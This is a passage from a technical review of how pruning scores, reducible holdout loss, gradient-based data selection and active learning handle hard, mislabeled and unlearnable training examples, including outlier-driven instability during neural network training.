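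Paul and colleagues did not test this explanation, but results on ImageNet support it. Sorscher and colleagues found that every pruning score they tried there made class sizes more unequal and that accuracy suffered, so they had to force the selection to keep the classes more balanced. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that the weakness is general, and that pruning by score is a poor choice when keeping 30 percent of the data or less.

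### Plentiful and scarce data

Whether to keep hard examples also depends on how many examples there are to begin with. Sorscher and colleagues worked this out for a simple classifier. A "teacher" with weights $T$ gives each random input $x$ the label $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, depending on the sign of $T\cdot x$. A "student" has to learn the weights from labeled inputs. The difficulty of an example is its margin,

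$$m = y\,(T\cdot x)$$

which is small for inputs close to the boundary between the classes. Someone prunes the data by margin, and the student trains on what is left. The important quantity is $\alpha$, the number of examples per parameter before pruning.

If $\alpha$ is large, keeping the examples with the smallest margins gives a much better student than keeping a random subset. If $\alpha$ is small, it gives a worse one, and keeping the examples with the largest margins works better. Examples far from the boundary locate it roughly, and examples close to it locate it exactly, so a student trained on a few examples that are all close to the boundary never gets the rough position right.

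Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal in networks trained on CIFAR-10, using EL2N to measure difficulty. The earlier pruning studies probably missed it because they started from full datasets. Advice to keep or drop hard examples can therefore be right for a dataset but wrong for a smaller sample of it.

The theory also predicts how much pruning can help. With randomly chosen data, the student's error falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. Most new examples lie far from the boundary and add little information. If one keeps a smaller fraction of the data as the dataset grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, because each of them still adds new information.

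This requires a very accurate ranking. In practice the margins come from a preliminary student, whose weights point in a slightly different direction from the teacher's. If the angle between them is 10 degrees, keeping less than 24 percent of the data brings no further improvement, however large the dataset. At 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent. A student 10 degrees off mislabels only about 5.6 percent of inputs (10/180), so even a fairly good model strictly limits how much data can usefully be pruned.

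In this theory the teacher never makes a mistake, so the hardest examples always have the right label. That helps explain why hard examples are useful in large datasets, but not why the top 500 images in CIFAR-10 were of so little use. To explain that result, the theory would have to include some labels that are wrong or impossible to infer from the input.

On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing scores, including two versions of EL2N. Most were better than random selection, but only a few matched training on the full dataset, and those needed about 80 percent of the images. The memorization score was the best, but computing it requires training a very large number of networks. A new score that used neither labels nor gradients did about as well as memorization until they had dropped 20 to 30 percent of the images. It favored unusual images, those farthest from the nearest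 cluster of similar images, using features from a network trained without labels.

### Separating the learnable from the noisy

A network can have a large error on an example because it has not learned it yet or because nobody could predict its label. Mindermann and colleagues separated the two by asking which training example would most reduce the loss on held-out data, meaning data set aside from training. Write $D$ for the data used so far, $H$ for the held-out labels and $a$ for the label of the candidate example. By Bayes' rule,

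$$\log p(H \mid D, a) = \log p(H \mid D) + \log p(a \mid D, H) - \log p(a \mid D)$$

The left side measures how well a model would predict the held-out labels after also learning the candidate. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so only the other two affect the ranking. Because loss is minus the log probability, those two terms add up to the candidate's current loss minus the loss it would have if the model had also learned the held-out data. Learning the candidate therefore reduces the loss on the held-out labels by exactly as much as learning the held-out data reduces the loss on the candidate.

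Updating the second loss after every step would take too much computation, so Mindermann and colleagues trained a separate model once, on the held-out data alone. The score, which they call reducible holdout loss or RHO-LOSS, is

$$\text{RHO}(a) = L_{\text{current}}(a) - L_{\text{held-out}}(a)$$

Some invented losses show how it treats different examples.

| Example | Current loss | Loss of held-out model | Reducible loss |
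|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Not yet learned, many similar ones in the data | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Wrong label | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Right label, but almost nothing similar in the data | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Ranking by loss would put the mislabeled example first, but ranking by reducible loss puts it near the bottom, because a model trained on other data has an equally high loss on it.

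At each training step, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch and trained on the tenth of it with the highest scores. The table gives final test accuracy in percent. Clothing-1M contains more than a million clothing pictures from the web, many of them mislabeled.

| Dataset | Largest gradient norm | Largest loss | Random | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61 | 90 | 87 | 91 |
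| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 23 | 28 | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 42 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 4 | 4 | 50 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M | 64 | 65 | 70 | 72 |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients was disastrous when 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The method selected a tenth of each large batch, about the same share that was mislabeled, so if mislabeled examples always had the largest gradients, the network would have trained on almost nothing else. These high-norm examples had a real but harmful effect on the network.

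The damage seems to have come from the extra weight given to high-norm examples. A variant called importance sampling still picked these examples more often but shrank their steps so that the average step was the same as with random selection. Its accuracy on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 was 84 percent, about the same as with random selection.

The CIFAR comparisons give RHO-LOSS some advantage, because all the methods trained on half of each dataset but only RHO-LOSS could use the other half, through its held-out model. On Clothing-1M, the other methods had all the data, and RHO-LOSS still did best. It reached 69 percent accuracy in 2 epochs, while random selection needed 30 epochs.

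The RHO-LOSS score does not distinguish wrong labels from rare but valid examples. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) explains that both get a low score because their current loss and held-out loss are both high. Mindermann and colleagues intended this, because an unusual example does little to reduce average test loss. In one of their tests, 80 percent of the images came from 20 of the 100 classes. Selection by loss or gradient norm picked more images from the other 80 classes than random selection did, while RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer than random selection.

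The method also takes extra computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested it on language models, lists three sources: training the held-out model, running that model over all the training data, and computing the loss on many examples that the method then discards. The first two matter less if many training runs share one held-out model. Mindermann and colleagues used the same small model for seven different network designs.

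### Pretraining language models

Pretraining, the main training of a language model, uses large amounts of web text, in which easy, noisy and useless passages are all common. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, pruned 7.6 billion tokens of such text by three scores: EL2N averaged over a passage's tokens, how exactly a model could reproduce the passage, and perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so it ranks passages in the same order as the loss. For each score, they trained new models with 124 million parameters on the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking.

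For both EL2N and perplexity, passages with middle scores made the best training data, and those with the lowest scores made the worst. The next table compares the best version of each method with training on all the text.

| Text kept | Result on new text |
|---|---|
| Middle 50% by perplexity | 0.97% lower perplexity than with all the text |
| Middle 30% by perplexity | 0.80% lower |
| Middle part by EL2N | No better than all the text, similar to random pruning |
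| Least reproducible part | No better than all the text, similar to random pruning |

The gains are small. A 1 percent drop in perplexity corresponds to a drop of about 0.01 in the average loss per token. The models trained on pruned data also trained for the same number of steps, so they repeated their smaller datasets more often.

EL2N may have performed poorly because it was computed with small models. Marion and colleagues used models of 124 million parameters for EL2N, but the best perplexity ranking came from a model with 52 billion. Switching from the small model to the large one improved perplexity pruning by 2.2 percent. At half the data, perplexity's advantage over EL2N was only 1.33 percent, so it could come entirely from the larger scoring model. Which examples counted as outliers also depended on the scoring model's training data, and small models trained on Wikipedia gave better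 rankings than those trained on web text.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, pruning the training data by perplexity lowered the model's perplexity by up to 1.5 percent compared with no pruning. But at this size even random pruning sometimes beat training on all the text, so beating the full dataset is weak evidence that a score is useful for pruning. The comparison with random pruning is more informative, and pruning by perplexity did better than random pruning at every pruning level.

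### Choosing data for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so researchers can feasibly compute a gradient for every example. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which the gains from data selection varied with the dataset and the number of examples chosen, and a 2024 finding that selection can take more compute than it saves. Methods from 2025 and 2026 treat large gradients very differently.

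The simplest approach is to keep the examples with high gradient norms. Bothe, Saffar and colleagues (2025), in *Through the telecom lens*, averaged each example's gradient norm over all epochs and retrained on the examples with the highest averages. One of their models, which predicted internet traffic in Milan, did as well with roughly 70 percent of the examples as with the full dataset. However, they didn't compare their subsets with random subsets of the same size. The Milan model only had to predict the next traffic value from the current one, and a random 70 percent of the examples might well have been enough for that. The result is therefore little evidence that gradient norm is a good way to choose examples.

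*Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead drops examples at both extremes of gradient size. Its method, GrADS, adds up the sizes of the gradients at a language model's first and last layers, averaged over tokens to reduce the effect of length. It then keeps the examples whose totals are most common. Liu and colleagues assumed that very small gradients belong to trivial examples and that unusually large ones often belong to noisy, confusing or overly difficult ones. They fine-tuned models on Chinese questions about medicine, law and finance. The table shows results for Qwen1.5-7B, where each selected set contains half of the data. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer, on a scale up to 100.

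| Training data | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| Random half | 3.5 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| Half chosen by perplexity | 4.9 | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| Half chosen by LESS | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.9 |
| Half chosen by GrADS | 5.4 | 20.3 | 13.4 |

GrADS beat the random half by 1.8 to 4.4 points but beat LESS by less than 1 point. On ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, LESS was ahead in law and finance. A half chosen simply by matching words also beat the full dataset on BLEU in all three subjects. The data apparently contained many examples that did not help, and several different methods could avoid some of them. GrADS removes examples with very low gradient norms as well as very high ones, so its lead over the random half can't be credited only to leaving out the high-norm outliers.

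A third approach looks at how much the gradient shrinks during training. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, trained five small sets of added parameters on top of GPT-2, an old and small language model, each from a different random start. For each example they recorded the average gradient norm after the first epoch, $G_1$, and after the second, $G_2$, along with $V$, the variance of the five norms after the second. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

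$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1}\cdot\frac{1}{V}$$

The first factor is the share of the gradient that disappeared, which is high for an example that the model is learning, whatever its initial norm. The second lowers the score of examples on which the five versions disagree. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a penalty for uncertainty, but it also penalizes large gradient norms. If one example's norms are around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another's are around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, their variances are 0.01 and 1, so the second example scores a hundred times lower for the same relative decline. An outlier whose gradient is still large after two epochs is therefore unlikely to be selected.

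They used the score to select 5, 10 or 15 percent of each of two datasets of 52,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the selected examples. Other language models then compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data. A win score of 1 means as many wins as losses. In one typical case, with 10 percent of the data, a random subset had a win score of 0.95, an earlier method called Superfiltering 1.08 and the new method 1.16. The new method matched or beat both in 19 of 24 cases. In one of the other five, Superfiltering was clearly ahead, by 1.15 to 1.01.

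In the ablations, ranking by the plain decline $G_1 - G_2$, which favors examples with large gradients, gave the worst results overall. Dividing by either $G_1$ or $V$ alone helped, but typically not as much as dividing by both. The rankings improved when gradient size counted for less, as they did in tracing facts to their sources.

LESS computes gradients for parameters throughout the model, which took at least 97 percent of the total computation for selection and fine-tuning in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Their replacement, LESSER, uses only the last layer's gradient, which is the sum over tokens of the prediction error times the features. The forward pass produces both the error and the features, so LESSER doesn't have to send the error back through the other layers. Its gradient extraction took about a tenth of the computation.

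Zhang and colleagues selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of 197,196 and fine-tuned four language models for five tasks, 60 combinations in all. The absolute difference between the results of LESSER and LESS averaged 1.3 points, and that between LESSER and random selection averaged 2.6. LESSER's average advantage over random selection was thus at most 2.6 points, and smaller if random selection sometimes won. Zhang and colleagues write that LESSER frequently improved on random selection.

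In another test, they sorted the pool by gradient similarity to the target task, divided it into ten groups and fine-tuned a separate model on 500 examples from each. Models trained on groups with higher similarity generally had a lower loss on the target task, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 for one of the language models. So gradient scores did predict real effects, at least for sets of 500 examples.

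### The same examples in different company

LESSER and LESS often ranked individual examples differently, yet the models trained on their selections performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the combined gradients of the selected examples. After they removed the component shared by all gradients, the cosine between LESSER's and LESS's batches was 0.29, compared with about zero for random batches. Two selections can move a model's parameters in similar directions without containing the same examples, so good results from a subset are not evidence that the score used to select it is accurate for any particular example.

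Average accuracy after removing a group of images can hide different effects within the group. Suppose that 300 of the 500 images with the highest EL2N scores had wrong labels and slightly lowered accuracy, while the other 200 were the only pictures of rare kinds of car or bird. Removing all 500 could still raise average accuracy, which would not show that the network could no longer recognize the rare kinds. Removing the images one at a time would not reveal this either, because random variation between training runs would hide each image's effect.

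Leaving out that whole group of images helped when the training set contained 40 percent of CIFAR-10 but not when it contained half, even though the images and their scores were the same.

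## Active learning when some examples cannot be learned

Unlike pruning, which starts from labeled data, active learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed, since labels are often expensive. Labeling examples a model is unsure about, or whose gradients are probably large, has often worked better than labeling random ones. Most of that advantage disappeared when the model could not learn a large share of the examples.

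In a labeling campaign, a model trains on a small random set of labeled examples and scores the unlabeled ones, known as the pool. People label a batch of high-scoring examples, a new model trains on the larger set, and the process repeats. Researchers usually simulate this by hiding the labels of an existing dataset and revealing them only for the examples a method selects. They then compare the resulting model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

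### Gradients without labels

Expected gradient length is the old criterion that averages the gradient norm over all possible labels. Ash and colleagues credit it to work by Settles and colleagues in 2008. Its formula is

$$\text{EGL}(x) = \sum_i p_i\,\|g^{(i)}\|$$

Here $g^{(i)}$ is the gradient the example would have with label $i$, and $p_i$ is the model's probability for that label. If a classifier is 98 percent sure that a photograph shows a cat, the expected length is only 0.05 times the length of the features, compared with 0.71 times when the probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. If the photograph really shows a dog, the true gradient is about 27 times as long as expected. The criterion therefore misses the model's confident mistakes, as BADGE does.

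BADGE, which uses the gradient for the model's top prediction, also avoids choosing many similar examples. It draws the batch one example at a time with k-means++. The first choice is random. After that, an example's chance of selection is proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. A near copy of a chosen example has a distance close to zero, so BADGE almost never picks it. Confident predictions all have gradients near zero, so once BADGE has picked one, it rarely picks another.

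Ash and colleagues tested BADGE in 33 combinations of dataset, network design and batch size, and it generally matched or beat the six alternatives. Margin sampling, a simple uncertainty method, picks the examples with the smallest gap between the two highest predicted probabilities. It did about as well as BADGE with batches of 100 or 1,000 and fell behind only with batches of 10,000. None of the alternatives selected by gradient norm alone, so the tests don't show how much of BADGE's success came from choosing examples with long gradients and how much from choosing varied ones.

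### The case for long gradients

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Active Learning via Improving Test Performance*, argued that active learning should look for long gradients because they lead to a lower test loss. Their argument starts from influence functions. With $n$ labeled examples and average curvature $H$, removing example $x$ raises the total test loss by approximately the left side of

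$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_j^\top H^{-1} g_x \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,\|g_x\|\,\Big\|\sum_j H^{-1}g_j\Big\|$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of test example $j$. The last factor is the same for every candidate, so the bound depends only on the candidate's gradient norm. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples with long gradients are the ones a training set can least afford to lose, and so the ones to label.

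Like the bound behind GraNd, this bound limits only the size of the effect, so labeling an example with a large gradient norm could also raise the test loss. The argument assumes that training examples generally help, which may be true on average but not for those with the largest gradient norms. Wang and colleagues warn in an appendix that an outlier can change a model a lot without improving its test performance.

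On CIFAR-10, ignoring direction made little difference to the estimate. Wang and colleagues chose 2,500 images by gradient norm and 2,500 by the full influence estimate, which they computed using the test data. The two sets shared between 92 and 99 percent of their images, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. This compares one estimate with another, not with the effect of retraining.

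The method reached 91.77 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 12,500 labels. Two competing methods needed 15,000 and 17,500 labels for similar accuracy. With no more than 40 percent of the labels, the method reached 94.39 percent, compared with 93.16 percent for training on all of them. It also did best on four other image datasets and on dividing street scenes into objects.

These results may be less informative about long gradients than they seem. Wang and colleagues computed the norm without a label in two ways. One takes the gradient of the loss averaged over all possible labels, and the other takes the gradient of the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With cross-entropy loss, the average loss is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is the entropy, so the two formulas are the same. The resulting score behaves very differently from expected gradient length, as these last-layer values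 show (in multiples of the feature length).

| Prediction | Expected gradient length | BADGE | Gradient of the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

Entropy is highest when the predicted probabilities are equal, where its gradient is zero. The score therefore favors fairly confident predictions and ranks the examples with the most uncertain predictions low. This could help if the pool contains examples that cannot be learned, but the benefit would come from avoiding the examples that expected gradient length ranks highest.

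### Questions that models could not learn

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on this task with five models, from logistic regression to a large pretrained network. They compared random selection with seven other selection methods. Four used the model's uncertainty or the disagreement between several versions of it, and three chose examples unlike those already labeled.

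The experiments used four datasets. VQA-2 had a pool of 400,000 questions written by people, and GQA had 900,000 generated by a computer. Karamcheti and colleagues also made two small datasets from VQA-2, one about sports and one about food, with 20 possible answers each, to rule out the thousands of possible answers in the full datasets as the cause of any failure. Campaigns started with between 5 and 50 percent of the pool labeled and added 10 percent at a time.

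No method consistently beat random selection, and some did worse. The main exception was picking the least confident predictions with one of the older network designs, which helped a little on the small datasets. On VQA-2, additional labels also helped little late in a campaign. A model that started with half the pool labeled improved by only 2 percent after receiving all the other labels.

To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues drew dataset maps, a tool from earlier work. They trained a model on the whole labeled pool and recorded the probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For each question, the average of these probabilities is called confidence, and their spread is called variability. A question that the model learns early has high confidence and low variability. One that it gets right in some epochs and wrong in others has high variability. The questions that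 the model never learned are in the corner of the map where both are low.

This corner contained 25 to 30 percent of the examples. Labeling errors, which earlier work had blamed for such examples, were too rare here to explain so many. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen hard-to-learn examples from VQA-2 and GQA, and all fell into recognizable groups. In VQA-2, the questions required reading text in the picture ("What is the word on the wall?") or outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's hood stands for. In GQA, the questions had several correct answers ("What is on the shelf?") or required several steps of reasoning.

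Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. Each question may look ordinary on its own, but as a group they differ from the rest of the data. They are outliers only for a particular kind of model. Current models can read text in photographs, so they could learn many of these VQA-2 questions, but questions with several correct answers would still be unlearnable.

The active learning methods picked these questions first. Karamcheti and colleagues sorted the examples by confidence and called those below 0.25 impossible. The methods used a large share of their early labels on impossible examples and picked easier ones only as those ran out. Random selection picked each kind in proportion to its share of the pool, so it got useful examples sooner.

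Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability and repeated the experiments. After they removed half the pool, active learning was up to two to three times as sample-efficient as random selection. Removing 25 percent helped less, and removing 10 percent helped least.

The removed half must have included more than collective outliers, because these made up at most 30 percent of the pool. The product is also low for very easy examples, whose variability is close to zero. But removing easy examples should mostly help random selection, which would otherwise waste labels on them, so the gain for active learning probably came from removing the unlearnable questions. This cleanup isn't possible in a real labeling campaign, because drawing the map requires a label for every example.

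### From uncertainty to gradient norm

None of the methods in this experiment used the gradient norm. Some of them are close to it, however. Picking the least confident prediction means ranking examples by $1-p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. For the same prediction, the error vector that BADGE uses satisfies

$$1-p_{\max} \;\le\; \|p-\hat y\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_{\max})$$

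where $\hat y$ is the predicted label. The vector's entry for that label has size $1-p_{\max}$, and its other entries add up to the same amount. So apart from the length of the features, the two scores never differ by more than a factor of 1.41. A question that leaves the model without a clear favorite ranks high on both.

The same reasoning applies once people have supplied the label. If an example is impossible, the model's average confidence in the correct answer is below 0.25, so the error vector's average length is above 0.75. If an example is easy, the average confidence is at least 0.75 and the average length is at most 0.35. Collective outliers therefore tend to have large gradients throughout training, unless their feature vectors are unusually short, yet the model still doesn't learn them. A search for label errors would probably flag them too, although most of their labels are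 right. Reducible loss would rank them low, but computing it requires the label.

Selecting by expected gradient length would therefore probably have failed on these pools too. It is less clear whether BADGE would have failed, because it also selects for variety, which might limit how many similar questions it picks. However, the methods in the experiment that selected only for variety also picked the collective outliers, which differed from the examples already labeled.

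### A second test, with pairs of sentences

In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) looked for the same problem in text. In their task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They combined 20,000 sentence pairs from each of three datasets, started with 500 labels and added 500 in each of seven rounds. They compared random selection with three methods: one uses entropy, one uses disagreement between versions of the model, and one tries to make the labeled set resemble the pool.

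Again, no method consistently beat random selection. Snijders and colleagues then removed the quarter of examples in each dataset with the lowest product of confidence and variability. The table shows the two uncertainty methods' lead over random selection, in percentage points of accuracy. The pool contained no examples from MNLI.

| Test set | Entropy, full pool | Entropy, cleaned pool | Disagreement, full pool | Disagreement, cleaned pool |
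|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| ANLI | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| WANLI | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI | +1.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +1.6 |

Seven of the eight comparisons improved, which supports the collective-outlier explanation. But most of the changes were no larger than the variation between runs, so the recovery was much weaker than in visual question answering.

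In a more direct experiment, Snijders and colleagues trained models without using active learning. They trained on 4,000 examples selected by difficulty, using the same four levels as Karamcheti and colleagues.

| Training examples | SNLI | ANLI | WANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 86.0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| Easy, medium and hard | 85.0 | 37.8 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Medium and hard | 76.3 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 69.8 |
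| All four levels | 79.1 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Hard and impossible | 33.6 | 34.0 | 45.9 | 32.7 |

Guessing would give about 33 percent accuracy. A model trained only on hard and impossible examples learned almost nothing useful for three of the four test sets. Hard examples had some value, since training on medium and hard ones together gave the best result on ANLI, the most difficult test set, though all the scores there were close to guessing. The impossible examples caused the damage in most cases. Adding them to the other three levels, while keeping the total at 4,000 examples, lowered accuracy on SNLI by almost 6 points.

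Examples were impossible to learn for different reasons in different datasets. In SNLI and WANLI, Snijders and colleagues often found a wrong label or no clear answer. In ANLI, the labels were more often right but the reasoning was difficult. One text gave a baseball player's date of birth as March 1989, and the model had to work out that "He is in his forties" was false. A better model could learn from that example, but not from one with a wrong label.

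### Waiting before using gradients

*Less Is More in the Long Tail* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a method that uses gradient norms only after the model has learned enough. The model has to outline one of 108 structures, such as the pancreas or a rib, in three-dimensional medical scans. Outlining a structure by hand is slow, and some structures are much rarer than others.

Their method, SASS, computes a gradient without a label. It compares the current model's outputs on parts of a scan with those of an earlier version and computes how far the earlier version's parameters would have to move to match. A large gradient means that the model's outputs on that scan have changed recently. Unlike a score based on uncertainty, this score may favor examples that the model is still learning over those it can't learn.

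SASS gives the gradient norm no weight for the first 40 of 300 epochs and favors small structures and those with few labels so far. After that, it starts using the norm once the model's accuracy on separate validation data has also passed a threshold. The norm's weight starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.7 by epoch 150. The next table shows the results with 40 percent of the pool labeled. Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and the true outline and is 1 for a perfect match.

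| Selection method | Average Dice | Dice on the 18 hardest structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.614 | 0.525 |
| Entropy | 0.628 | 0.538 |
| BADGE | 0.637 | 0.549 |
| SASS | 0.688 | 0.622 |
| All labels | 0.700 | 0.610 |

Only part of SASS's lead came from gradients. Du and colleagues started from random selection and added SASS's components one at a time. Favoring small and underrepresented structures raised Dice by 2.2 points, using the gradient norm added another 1.5, and changing the weights over time added 1.3. Other components, such as a limit on ribs and vertebrae, added the remaining 2.4 points. SASS also used about 15,000 labeled validation examples to decide which structures needed more data, on top of a labeling budget of about 28,000. BADGE doesn't use such information, so the comparison favors SASS.

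Starting to use gradients at epoch 20 gave worse results than starting at epoch 40, and starting much later than epoch 40 also gave somewhat worse results.

### The pool and the stage of training

The studies disagree about whether uncertain, high-gradient examples are worth labeling, and the make-up of the pool explains much of the disagreement. Selection by uncertainty or gradients beat random selection on CIFAR-10 and the medical scans, where most examples are probably learnable, but failed on VQA-2 and GQA, where more than a quarter were not learnable. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Karamcheti and colleagues, who kept the task and models the same and found that active learning improved step by step as they removed more of the pool.

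The small sports and food datasets fit this explanation less well, because active learning failed to beat random selection on them even though they had fewer hard-to-learn questions than the full VQA-2. The methods still favored the harder questions, so a smaller share of them may be enough to cancel the benefit. Some pools may also leave too little room for improvement. On SNLI alone, random selection reached 87.1 percent and the best method reached 87.6.

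The stage of training matters partly because early scores are poor estimates of the true gradient. With 10 percent of CIFAR-10 labeled, one version of the score used by Wang and colleagues identified only 703 of the 2,500 images with the longest true gradients. With 40 percent labeled, it identified 2,448. This fits the best starting point for SASS. It also fits what Ash and colleagues often saw, that selecting for variety worked better in early rounds and selecting for uncertainty worked better later.

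More training doesn't solve the problem of unlearnable examples, however. On VQA-2, active learning did relatively better when it began with 200,000 labels than with 40,000, but it still didn't beat random selection. In the experiments with sentence pairs, the uncertainty methods picked mostly easy examples at first and moved toward hard and impossible ones as the number of labels grew. Training reduces a model's uncertainty about the examples it can learn, so the ones that remain uncertain are increasingly those it can't.

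## Outliers observed during training

Observing a network during training can reveal effects that comparing finished models would miss. Small groups of high-norm outliers can make training unstable even when their gradients nearly cancel. The same batch of data can disrupt training at one point and have no effect at another, so whether an example is an outlier depends partly on the state of the model. Limiting the norm of each example's gradient during training has reduced memorization but made models less accurate on rare groups.

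### Sky means plane

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and recorded the loss on every training image after each step. They used full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at each step, so random differences between batches could not explain any changes in loss. After a given step, they picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen most and sorted them into groups by eye.

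The groups came in pairs. One pair was planes against a bright blue sky and other things against a similar sky. When a step strengthened the link between sky and the label "plane", the loss fell on the planes and rose on the other images. The next step did the opposite. Another pair was cars and trucks, which both have wheels and headlights. Rosenfeld and Risteski call such features opposing signals because a step that helps one group hurts the other by a similar amount.

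For several pairs, they also measured each image's gradient norm and the curvature of its loss. Both were consistently much larger than for random training images. These images were therefore high-norm outliers, even though a picture of a plane against a blue sky is ordinary and correctly labeled.

### Gradients cancel but curvatures add up

The two groups can nearly cancel in the average gradient and still affect training, because gradients of opposite sign cancel while the curvatures here are all positive and add up. In the least-squares data with the extra point (5, 4), the gradients of that point and B = (5, 10) cancel at the minimum, but each point adds 25 to the curvature of the total loss, so the pair raises it from 5 to 55.

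Curvature limits how large the training steps can be. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by

$$1 - \eta\lambda$$

If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The two points therefore reduce the largest stable step size from 0.4 to 0.036, but they don't change where training ends.

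A step size of 0.04, just above the limit, multiplies the distance by −1.2 at each step. The table shows the losses when the slope starts at 1.28.

| Slope | Loss on (5, 10) | Loss on (5, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (minimum) | 4.50 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| 1.28 | 6.48 | 2.88 | 9.36 |
| 1.54 | 2.60 | 6.92 | 9.52 |
| 1.23 | 7.47 | 2.28 | 9.75 |

At each step, one point's loss more than doubles and the other's falls by more than half, but their sum rises by only about 2 percent. In a large dataset, where such pairs are a small fraction of the examples, the swings would be even harder to see in the average loss.

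### Why the curvature grows

In least squares the curvature is fixed, but in a neural network it usually grows during training, which is called progressive sharpening. This growth often continues until the steps are almost too large to be stable. Training then stays near that limit, with the loss going up and down but falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability in 2021.

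Rosenfeld and Risteski offer an explanation based on opposing signals. An untrained network has no features for telling birds from planes, but it does respond to large areas of blue. The fastest way to reduce its loss is to predict "plane" for blue pictures with a probability close to the fraction that are planes. As training continues, the network amplifies useful signals, and its response to blue grows with them. A tiny change in how it uses blue then changes its predictions for every picture with sky, so the loss becomes very sensitive to that change, which means its curvature grows.

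Eventually the steps overshoot, and the two groups' losses swing more and more widely until the overall loss jumps. After that, the network either relies less on sky, which lowers the curvature, or moves to a different region of parameter values.

To test this account, they showed the network a synthetic picture, a plain sky-blue square. Its predictions for the square first settled while the length of its internal feature vector grew rapidly. The predictions then began to alternate between "plane" and other classes from one step to the next, and the feature vector slowly shrank. Squares of other colors gave similar results. In a second network design, the feature vector shrank less.

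In the second network, the feature vectors for these squares kept growing when a very small step size prevented the overshooting. Rosenfeld and Risteski infer that the swings discourage a network from relying on simple features such as background color. They also prove that the curvature first falls and then grows in a simplified two-layer linear model with a rare but strong opposing signal. The proof doesn't cover the swings, which they observed in simulations.

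### Text, random batches and Adam

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 trained on web text. After a colon, some texts continue with "the" and others start a new line, and the losses on these two groups swung in opposite directions. Texts that put the period before a closing quotation mark and texts that put it after formed another such pair.

Most networks train on small random batches. When Rosenfeld and Risteski used batches of 128 images, the losses on the paired groups still tended to move in opposite directions, though not at every step, since a batch may contain more of one group than the other. These losses varied much more than the loss on a random group of the same size.

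They then compared optimizers on a small network by tracking its position along the direction of highest curvature. Plain gradient descent with random batches jumped from one side of the minimum to the other. Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, moved smoothly along one side, and its steps in that direction shrank sharply near the minimum.

To test whether this behavior could explain Adam's success, they built an optimizer that takes a fixed-size step for any parameter with a large gradient and an ordinary step for the rest. Like Adam, it also gives less weight to the most recent gradient. It matched Adam on CIFAR-10 and early in GPT-2's training. On CIFAR-10, changing the step size for the parameters with smaller gradients by a factor of ten million made no visible difference. The experiment separates large from small gradients by parameter rather than by training example, so it is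 only indirect evidence about outliers.

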